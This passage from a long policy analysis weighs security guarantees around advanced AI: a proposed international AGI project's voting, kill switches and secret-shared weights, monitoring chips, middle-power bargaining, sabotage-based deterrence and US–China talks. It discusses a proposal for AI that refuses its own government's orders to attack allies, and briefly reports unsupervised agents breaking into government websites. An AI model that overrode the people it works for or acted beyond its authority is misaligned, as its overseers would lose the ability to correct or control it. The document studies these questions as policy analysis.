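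The 1964 Intelsat agreement was temporary, and the United States kept its commitment to renegotiate it. From 1973 a new agreement capped the American vote at 40 percent and began to transfer management away from the American company that had run the system. So a dominant state can promise to share power later and then do so. But the United States wanted Intelsat partly to win friends in the Cold War, and a satellite network did not give it the means to dominate the other members.

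MacAskill's project would also begin with a temporary treaty, which its members would replace within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought favors waiting because it expects people to design better institutions after more thought and with help from AI. However, Intelsat's members renegotiated when the allies had become more capable, while members of an AGI project would renegotiate when the United States might need them least.

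In the international AGI project proposed in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Countries in good standing would share another 10 percent of the equity, and new members and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. The series defends this arrangement as necessary to get the United States to join and as a way to avoid bureaucracy.

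Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. These decisions include when to deploy a model or release its weights, what limits to put on its goals and behavior, and how to enforce the project's agreements. The United States could veto any of them but would need the agreement of five other founders to pass one.

The requirement for support from five more founders may matter more than the requirement for a two-thirds vote. Companies would own equity but have no votes, and MacAskill lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. If companies bought all the equity on sale and its share of the votes were left out of the count, the United States would cast 52 of the remaining 67 votes, or 78 percent. It could then reach two-thirds on its own, and the need for the other founders' support would be the only check.

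A member could ignore a vote, so MacAskill adds physical controls. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centers, in case the United States tried to take them over after the project had built AGI. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders.

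Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests doing this with Shamir's Secret Sharing, a cryptographic method. In its simplest form, it hides a secret number as the point where a straight line crosses an axis, and gives each holder one other point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and find the number, but one holder alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require six holders, the method uses a curve that takes six points to determine. If the secret were the key to the weights, any four of the nine founders could block access by refusing to take part.

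This works best while the model is in storage. To run it, a data center has to decrypt the weights, which gives whoever controls the building and its machines a chance to copy them. The kill switches are meant to deal with that, but they would have to work before a copy left the building. If any one founder could use them alone, an attacker could also shut down the project by deceiving or threatening a single government.

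MacAskill thinks the United States might reject the switches. He mentions Lukas Finnveden's alternative, in which each founder would own a share of the chips and could destroy that share. If the shares matched the location of the data centers, the other founders could destroy only half of the computing power. That would hurt the United States but leave it with the other half and possibly a copy of the model.

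### Who could enforce a pledge to a non-member?

A country outside the project would be in good standing if it refrained from cyberattacks and other aggression against members and verifiably did not try to train a model with more than 10^27 calculations without the project's permission. That threshold is ten times the level at which governments had begun to scrutinize training runs by 2024. In return, the country would get the benefits described earlier, including a share of the profits and the pledge about its sovereignty.

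The profit share would be small for most countries. Half of the reserved 10 percent would go to countries in equal parts and half according to population. With 150 countries in good standing, each would get a thirtieth of 1 percent from the equal half.

A non-member would have no vote, no kill switch and no part of the weights. If the United States broke the pledge, the country could ask the project to act, but enforcement is a major decision, which the American votes could block. The project's members would also decide whether the country was still in good standing. If the country struck back with a cyberattack, the members could treat that as aggression and cut it off from trade in AI.

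A country that gave up frontier training could not easily return to it, because the draft treaty lets only members buy frontier chips. It would depend on another founder to use a shutdown switch or withhold part of the key on its behalf. That founder would have to shut down AI that its own hospitals and banks relied on, and anger Washington, for a country it had never promised to defend.

A breach might also be hard to recognize. A government could use AI to break into another country's networks or influence its elections, and the victim might not know for years. Russia's seizure of Crimea, by contrast, was plain to see, even though Moscow at first denied that the soldiers were Russian. MacAskill's draft does not define a violation of sovereignty, so a member could also deny that a particular act was one.

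The plan has a remedy for some of these problems. Any country may buy equity and become a member, which would give it votes and access to chips, though not the founders' physical controls. A non-member that already had an American defense treaty would keep it, but that treaty covers attacks by parties other than the United States.

The plan's weaknesses matter less if AI advances more slowly than MacAskill feared. He has become more hesitant about an international project since writing the proposal, because he now expects a smaller surge in capabilities from AI that improves its own software. With a smaller surge, the guarantor would gain a smaller lead, and its allies would have longer to respond if it broke its word.

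### What chips could prove or block

Aarne and Petrie would rely less on governments' goodwill. In their scheme, a second processor inside each advanced AI chip would monitor the chip's work and either report on it or block certain tasks. They think this could support both their sovereignty guarantees, one about nuclear deterrents and the other about powerful new weapons.

Verifying the nuclear promise would mean checking that a country was not inventing a new missile defense or a way to destroy another country's nuclear forces in one strike. Nobody can list such inventions in advance, so inspectors would have to monitor all of the country's research. Aarne and Petrie think this might become possible if AI systems running on monitored chips eventually did most research, though it would be intrusive. For the promise about other weapons, a chip inside an autonomous drone could show that developers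 had trained the drone's AI to refuse offensive missions. Aarne and Petrie call this among the most speculative ideas in their report. The owner might also replace the chip when war came, and they have no settled answer to that problem.

They contrast these promises with balance of power guarantees, which would keep one state from getting too far ahead in the first place. The chips could fairly easily enforce a limit on the number of calculations in a training run. But a state with more computing power could still use it to find better algorithms and so gain more from each permitted run.

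The leading state could instead agree to share its best models. The weights would stay locked inside the monitored chips, which could be in an ally's own data center. The ally could use the model in private, the supplier could not withdraw it, and a thief could not easily extract it. An ally with such a copy would have kept its access during the cut-off of June 2026. Another option is a mutual veto, in which one bloc's chips stop working unless the other bloc regularly renews their license. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use the veto often. They think it is valuable because a lagging state could use it to bargain for a slowdown or a share of the technology.

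Aarne and Petrie's main caveat about sovereignty guarantees resembles the commitment problem. A lagging state would let the leader continue developing AI as long as it avoided foreseeable dangerous technologies. By the time someone discovered an unforeseen one, the lagging state might be at a massive technological and economic disadvantage, with little left to bargain with. They therefore expect lagging states to press early for a balance of power guarantee, while leaders would much prefer to offer a sovereignty guarantee, which lets them keep their lead.

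The scheme could take two forms. Under a verification agreement, chips would only send reports. Any state could stop reporting, but the others would notice and could stop complying too, so the first to cheat would gain little. Under a rules agreement, chips would block forbidden work, and no state could change the rules without the signatures of all or most participants. This agreement would be harder to abandon suddenly, but a state that secretly found a way around the rules could get ahead while they still restricted everyone else's chips. Aarne and Petrie think verification would probably be more stable.

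They also model whether two rival blocs would keep such an agreement. If winning an AI race is worth about 1.5 times as much to each bloc as the present balance, and the first to cheat would have up to a 75 percent chance of winning, a perceived risk of catastrophe of around 10 percent could deter both from cheating.

A simplified version shows why this result may not apply to an ally and its guarantor. Suppose the present balance is worth 1 to each side, winning is worth 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe is worth nothing. If the risk of catastrophe is 12 percent and the side that cheats first has a 75 percent chance of winning otherwise, cheating is worth 0.88 × 0.75 × 1.5, or 0.99, slightly less than keeping the agreement. If the cheater is far ahead and has a 95 percent chance of winning, cheating is worth 1.25, and the risk of catastrophe would have to be about 30 percent to deter it.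 The agreement is most stable between near equals, but the allies that most need protection from their guarantor are much weaker than it is.

States would also have to trust the chips, which is hard if the guarantor designs them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build one of two processors that have to agree before the chip does anything. A country outside both blocs could then trust the chip if it believed the blocs were not colluding. Nobody has yet built such chips to a standard that rival governments would accept, so these guarantees are not available to an ally deciding about its AI program now.

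### What middle powers could bargain with

Forethought's separate plan for middle powers, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, is based on supplies that these countries can already withhold. According to MIRI, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, and two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the special memory those processors need. The middle powers would keep supplying the United States in return for access to frontier models on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces.

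Countries under a security guarantee could strengthen their position by hosting secure data centers for American developers in return for guaranteed access, or by buying large stakes in those developers. They could also rely so heavily on American AI that cutting them off would hurt its suppliers, though a cutoff would hurt these countries too. The plan does not recommend national frontier programs, because these countries would find it very hard to catch up.

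If Washington refused, they would have to be willing to sell chips and chip-making machines to China instead. Forethought admits that this is far outside normal political debate, but sees no other credible alternative to depending on American goodwill. The threat would make more sense for the Netherlands than for Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, because selling to China would strengthen the country those three most fear.

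The two sides' threats also take effect at different speeds. An American order can cut off a hosted model within hours, as in June 2026. If the Netherlands stopped selling chipmaking machines, American data centers would keep running on the chips they already had, and the effect would grow over months and years as those chips aged. The Netherlands also partly depends on the United States, since ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego.

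Belfield thinks that if Washington tried to develop frontier AI alone, its allies might threaten to start a joint project without it, using Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. But the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defense against China. Belfield doubts that they could defend themselves if Washington withdrew, or that Britain or France would extend their nuclear umbrellas to them. Washington could therefore use the guarantee meant to reassure these allies to silence them, much as it used its protection to press allies over nuclear weapons.

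The allies' leverage may still be enough for modest demands. MacAskill argues that threats to withhold supplies might not need to be very credible if the allies asked for little, since the United States would still control most of what happened. He also suggests that a small group of democracies should agree among themselves before approaching Washington. A joint position would make it harder for the United States to threaten them one at a time.

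A deal on chips would eventually face the commitment problem too, because the United States might stop needing foreign chips. Forethought's plan for middle powers offers two ways to make the deal last. One is to give allies kill switches for American data centers, so they could respond if the United States cut off their access. The other is to build advanced AI that refuses to help any country crush middle powers, whatever its government orders. Under this plan, the United States could still grow richer than everyone else, and its allies would have less reason to attack its data centers.

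The refusal would be binding only if it survived retraining, replacement by a newer model and the use of force against the data centers. American leaders would in effect be permanently handing part of their military power to a machine, which Forethought admits voters might find insane. Allies would also have trouble checking that the refusal was binding. They would need to know whether the people and other AI systems of the United States could ever overpower the AI that refused, which Forethought compares to predicting who would win a civil war. It suggests that allies start soon, before their leverage shrinks, with smaller demands such as seeing the instructions that govern AI in the American government.

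Belfield thinks the structure of a joint project offers some protection. A rival may fear that one leader will secretly decide to launch a surprise attack with advanced AI, but it would be hard to persuade several allied governments and companies to take part in secret. The members would also have to tell one another when a training run was due and how much computing power it would use, and they could share some of this information with the rival. Sharing it among members would also give allies early warning about their guarantor.

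It would not give them control, however. Belfield expects the United States to make the decisions after consulting the others, and its security services to guard data centers on American soil. Allies could object or leave, but leaving would matter less once the United States had the finished model. If AI systems did most of the work, an attack might also need few people, and having to persuade others would be less of an obstacle.

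### Comparing the designs

The table compares these arrangements from the point of view of a state that has given up frontier training. The entries for AI are judgments, since no government has tried any of these arrangements with AI.

| Arrangement | Who could break the promise | How soon others might notice | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Memorandum | Any of the three powers | Within days, for an invasion | Consult, or choose to send aid |
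| Pledge to non-members of Intelsat for AGI | The United States or the project | Perhaps years, for covert interference | Appeal to the founders |
| Founding membership of Intelsat for AGI | The United States, by seizing data centers or weights | Quickly, if their own staff are present | Use kill switches or withhold parts of the key |
| Belfield's allied partnership | The United States | Possibly before the event, through shared plans | Object, or withdraw money and supplies |
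| Chips that report their work | Any participant | Quickly if reports stop, later if someone tampers | Stop complying too |
| Chips that enforce rules | A state that secretly evades the rules | Possibly too late | Try to remove the limits on their own chips |
| Chip supplies in return for access | Either side | At once | Withhold supplies, with a delayed effect |
| AI that refuses to attack allies | Anyone able to retrain or replace it | Perhaps only when it obeys | Very little by then |

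Founding membership gives an ally the strongest position, because the ally could act without asking the United States. But MacAskill's list has only eight such allies and leaves out France, Poland and Taiwan. Reporting chips would give the next strongest position, if they can be built, and could cover more countries. A simple pledge depends most on the guarantor's good faith and requires the least from the guarantor.

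Besides a pledge, non-members could insist on compensation in advance and a copy of the model that they could keep using after a dispute, much as Ukraine received reactor fuel while it was still giving up its warheads. They could also ask to hold part of the key, so that nobody could decrypt the weights without it. The United States would probably resist giving outsiders a veto, but it might accept an independent inspector with access to records of how the models were used.

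In the worked example, a 5 percent chance of coercion by the guarantor raised the credibility needed to stop a national program from 0.69 to 0.83. If a founder's kill switch cut that chance to 1 percent, the figure would fall to 0.72. A non-member with only a written pledge would still need a credibility of about 0.83.

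## Rivals that no alliance protects

American guarantees helped keep allies from building nuclear weapons, but they did not limit the superpowers' arsenals. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, the year before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. The Soviet stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s, when the world had roughly 70,000 warheads. If West Germany, Japan and South Korea had each built an arsenal the size of France's today, they would have added about 870 warheads, or a little over 1 percent of that total. Their restraint mattered beyond the warhead count, because each new nuclear state adds a government that could start a nuclear war. But it did almost nothing to slow the arms race between the superpowers, neither of which had a stronger ally that could offer it a guarantee.

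Some threatened states had no guarantor they could rely on. India lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a nuclear bomb two years later. India sought protection from the existing nuclear powers, did not get a promise it trusted, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Pakistan belonged to two American-backed alliances, but the United States supported them to contain communism and did not fight for Pakistan in its wars with India in 1965 and 1971. In January 1972, weeks after Pakistan lost what is now Bangladesh, its leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto told his scientists to build a nuclear bomb. Israeli prime minister David Ben-Gurion asked President Kennedy for a security guarantee in 1963, but Kennedy declined to give a formal one. Most historians think Israel had its first nuclear weapons by 1967.

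All three cases fit the substitution argument, since each state faced a serious enemy that no ally was bound to fight. They also show that guarantees cannot help states like these unless someone is willing to give them.

### How much of the AI race a guarantee could reach

The United States and China dominate AI more than the superpowers' share of nuclear technology might suggest. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, partly from customs records, that 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself, leaving about 18 percent for everyone else. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, says the American share of new computing power rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, but many of them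 are less powerful.

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power vary with the method. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, which may account for about a third of China's total. A count of large computing clusters in May 2025 gave China 15 percent and the United States about three-quarters, leaving roughly 10 percent for other countries. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, puts the European Union below 5 percent.

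Frontier training is even more concentrated. A chart by Dror Poleg, which uses Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models. Mistral in France and South Korea's national developers account for very little.

If every American ally accepted a perfect guarantee and gave up frontier training, this would affect at most 10 to 18 percent of the world's AI computing power and almost none of today's frontier training. That range counts every country except the United States and China as an ally. The real figure would be lower, because India and the Gulf states have no American defense treaty and some of the chips in allied countries belong to American companies. If the allies entered a joint project with the United States, they would bring their money and researchers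 to the American side of the race rather than take them out of it.

The benefit would come mainly from preventing future programs in the few allies that could afford them. If those allies did not build military AI, a later agreement between Washington and Beijing would have fewer parties to satisfy and fewer data centers to inspect.

### How protecting an ally can alarm its rival

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, so that it arms too. *The Inadvertent Effect of Assurance on Nuclear Proliferation* (Bohner 2013), a student paper at the US Air War College, argues that scholars study how a guarantee affects the ally but neglect how it affects the ally's enemy. The United States and Japan signed a new security treaty in 1960 and were planning joint operations in the region by 1963. When China tested its first bomb in 1964, it blamed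 growing American nuclear threats. The test led Japan to ask Washington for more reassurance, which in Bohner's account could alarm China again.

The timing is weak evidence for this. Mao Zedong's government decided in January 1955 to build a nuclear bomb, so the 1960 treaty cannot have started the program. But the decision came about six weeks after the United States signed a defense treaty with Taiwan, and that earlier guarantee may have contributed to it.

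In Bohner's later example, the United States and Japan expanded their work on missile defense in 2005 and 2006, and American forces deployed Patriot interceptors in Japan. China developed countermeasures and continued to enlarge its arsenal. It had few missiles that could reach the United States, and an effective shield might have stopped those that survived an American first strike. China's growing arsenal worried Japan. An ally in more danger needs a more credible guarantee, so a guarantee that provokes a rival may have to become stronger just to have the same effect.

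A joint AI project could provoke China in a similar way. Its members, including the United States, could together hold 72 to 90 percent of the world's AI computing power. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine what would follow if artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, gave its first owner a decisive military advantage, which would have to include the ability to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. China and Russia would then have good reason to treat an American project as a threat to their survival, and might attack data centers or chip factories before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who wants to race to build ASI for this advantage must also accept that rivals may use force to stop them. They do not claim that ASI would provide the advantage.

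In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies scale up AI quickly, deny its rivals chips, gain military superiority and then share the benefits with countries that supported it. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The Hopium Wars* that this strategy "virtually guarantees" that China would race as well, and that both sides would cut corners on safety. China was already competing, however, so the question is how much harder the strategy would make it compete.

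How much a joint AGI project would alarm China depends on what its leaders believe about AI. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If so, a joint project might not frighten them much at first. But if nine governments pooled their resources to build AGI, Chinese skeptics might begin to take the idea more seriously.

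### Would several members reassure a rival?

Rivals may still be easier to reassure about a joint project than about a purely American one. As Belfield pointed out, members would have to tell one another about planned training runs and could pass some of this information on to rivals. China would then have evidence from several governments, some of which would have their own reasons to object to an American attack. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a short online post, argues that any front-runner in AI threatens states that lack adequate assurances and that early cooperation is the least burdensome remedy. It favors a shared program under oversight that outsiders can verify.

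Shared control may do little to reassure rivals. The plan to share control of the Multilateral Force among NATO governments did not reassure Moscow, because West Germany would have been one of them. Beijing might similarly object to Japan, which is on Forethought's list of founders, because Japan invaded China in the 1930s.

The same history suggests how guarantees can calm a rival. Moscow badly wanted West Germany to renounce nuclear weapons, and the American alliance made it easier for Bonn to do so. China might likewise prefer Japan to rely on American protection rather than have its own frontier military AI program.

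Sharing information about training runs would address only part of China's concern. A notice that a run will use 10^27 calculations shows how large the run is, but not whether the members will use the model to design weapons. Rivals would also need access to the project's later work, which its members might consider too sensitive to share.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defense

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program on ways to stop Soviet missiles, including weapons in space. Soviet leaders saw it as a threat. If only one side had an effective shield, it could strike first and rely on the shield to stop the few missiles launched in return.

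Reagan responded by promising to share the technology. In a letter to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in July 1986, he proposed that both countries limit themselves to research and testing until the end of 1991. After that, a country that wanted to deploy a missile defense would first have to offer a plan for sharing its benefits and abolishing ballistic missiles. If the two had not agreed within two years, either could deploy its system on six months' notice. The Soviet Union would therefore have had no right to receive the technology if negotiations failed.

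At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev told Reagan that he could not take the offer to share the SDI missile shield seriously, because the United States would not even share oil-drilling equipment or milking machines. He also had reason to doubt the offer because the shield did not exist yet and a later president could withdraw it. Sharing the design would also have shown Soviet engineers how to defeat the shield, so Washington had good reason to keep the best parts secret. The summit broke down over Gorbachev's demand that SDI research stay in the laboratory for ten years.

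Fourteen months later, the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished a class of land-based missiles. It allowed each side's inspectors to watch the other destroy its missiles and to monitor a factory on the other's territory, but it contained no promise to share defenses.

An American offer to share defensive AI with China would face the same doubts. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, three days later, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.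 China would also remember that Washington had cut off even its allies in June.

A U.S. offer to share an AI system with China would be credible only if the system already worked and the United States handed it over before its own copy gave it an advantage. Hosted access would be useless because China would not send its power grid's code to American servers. A copy of the model would also give China a means of attack, and China would still worry that the developers had hidden a weakness in it.

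Sharing only the fixes would be easier. The United States and China run much of the same open-source software, so when a developer publishes a fix, Chinese users can install it without having to trust the US government. Rivals can also share safety methods. In 1962 a Pentagon official publicly described the code locks that the United States was putting on its nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones.

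### What rivals could use instead of a guarantee

Rivals cannot protect each other as allies do, because each is the danger the other fears. They can exchange negative assurances, but these face the same commitment problem. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think Russia would take no comfort in an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say beforehand that would bind it afterwards. Like Forethought, he considers AI that would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but he doubts Washington would accept this restriction.

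The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 shows that negative assurances can work between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union promised not to build missile defenses covering their whole territory, which left each vulnerable to the other. Neither had to trust the other's intentions, because satellites could detect the large radars that such a defense needed, and each side had time to respond to what it saw the other building. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

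Katzke and Futerman want a comparable agreement for superintelligence. They describe a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to racing but will race if it expects the other to do so. Suppose, for illustration, that mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, a race between both is worth 1, racing alone is worth 2 and holding back alone is worth 0. If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, restraint is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Restraint is better if q is above one half, so inspections can prevent a race by raising q above that level.

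If racing alone were worth 4 instead of 2, racing would be worth 1 + 3q. That is always more than the 3q that restraint is worth, so a government would race even if it were certain that its rival would not. Whether inspections are enough therefore depends on how much governments value winning. Katzke and Futerman argue that winning would be worse than mutual restraint, because the winner would risk war during the race, might lose control of its own AI and could see its political system taken over by whoever ran the project. A government that dismissed these dangers would need some other reason not to race.

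Katzke and Futerman also expect verification to be feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and only loosely tied to the economy. This fits poorly with Vaynman and Volpe's view that civilian and military AI are deeply integrated. Katzke and Futerman may be right about a single enormous training run, but their argument is weaker if developers reach superintelligence gradually by improving commercial models.

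### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base deterrence on threats instead of promises of protection. They argue that rivals will sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI, and that this prospect can deter states from trying. The sabotage might escalate from covert interference in a training run to missile strikes on data centers. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and think it already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers.

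The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens to destroy a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. If MAIM worked, a lagging state would not need to trust the leading state's promises, since it could stop the project itself. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to set out in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities and allow rivals to see more of what happens inside them.

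Critics doubt that the threat would deter a determined state. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND point out that a state that halts its program loses the same thing it would lose to sabotage, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would still push the state towards safer methods and force it to spend money on protecting its data centers, which is a more modest result than preventing the race. Rehman's group also worries that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but think it comes from the race to superintelligence itself, whatever policy governments adopt.

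The critics also disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about when a state should attack. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rivals must not cross the line into "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research that produces ever better AI. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that this process might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years. Delaney raises the opposite problem, that if a country automates its research gradually, no single step may seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague line can still deter, as American threats to respond to a devastating cyberattack apparently do.

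Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three claims and estimates the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones hold:

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects an American lead in superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless | 70% |
| China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |
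| All three | about 25% |

These are one researcher's guesses, and he notes that the claims affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. He takes the argument seriously but gives it only a one in four chance of describing what will happen. He also thinks Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage, because Russia has little hope of competing in AI.

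MAIM could make membership of a joint project more dangerous for American allies. MacAskill's design puts half of the computing power in founding countries other than the United States, and those data centers would be obvious targets. The Netherlands or Japan might then be drawn into a war over an American decision about training, which is a new form of entrapment. Existing guarantees would offer limited reassurance, because Article 5 covers covert sabotage least clearly of all kinds of attack.

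Sabotage-based deterrence also conflicts with sharing defensive AI. MAIM works only while data centers remain vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting them in ways a rival might see as a drastic escalation. If the United States gave its allies AI that made their data centers much harder to break into, Beijing might see this the way Moscow saw SDI. Weak security is also dangerous because criminals could steal the model weights. A balance between the two risks would be hard to agree on in private, let alone with a rival.

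### The US–China AI dialogue

Washington and Beijing have started to talk about some of these dangers. On September 25, 2026, after Xi visited the White House, the American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, using Trump's preferred name for AI. China confirmed the agreement the next day but called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which otherwise closely match. Under both, the two countries would exchange views on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange by or in November, and set up a direct channel for reporting AI incidents.

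In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, which the incident channel could help with. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that unsupervised OpenAI agents broke into government websites in Australia and the United States. If an American agent did the same in China, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack unless Washington could quickly explain what had happened.

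Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He then described the commitment more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The narrower version would allow autonomous drones to choose their own targets once a person had launched the operation. In the Chinese account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. Neither government appears to have published an agreed text. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had already agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

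None of these commitments limits how either country trains its models or gives the other a way to check. In Shenzhen, Trump also told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. Veja reported that the two governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel. The closest Cold War parallel may be the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline was not a guarantee either, but less than two months later the two governments signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests.

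A similar step on AI does not seem close. Chip controls still caused friction at the Shenzhen meeting, and George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that the two sides would make progress more easily on farm trade than on AI (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and an expiring trade truce still to settle.
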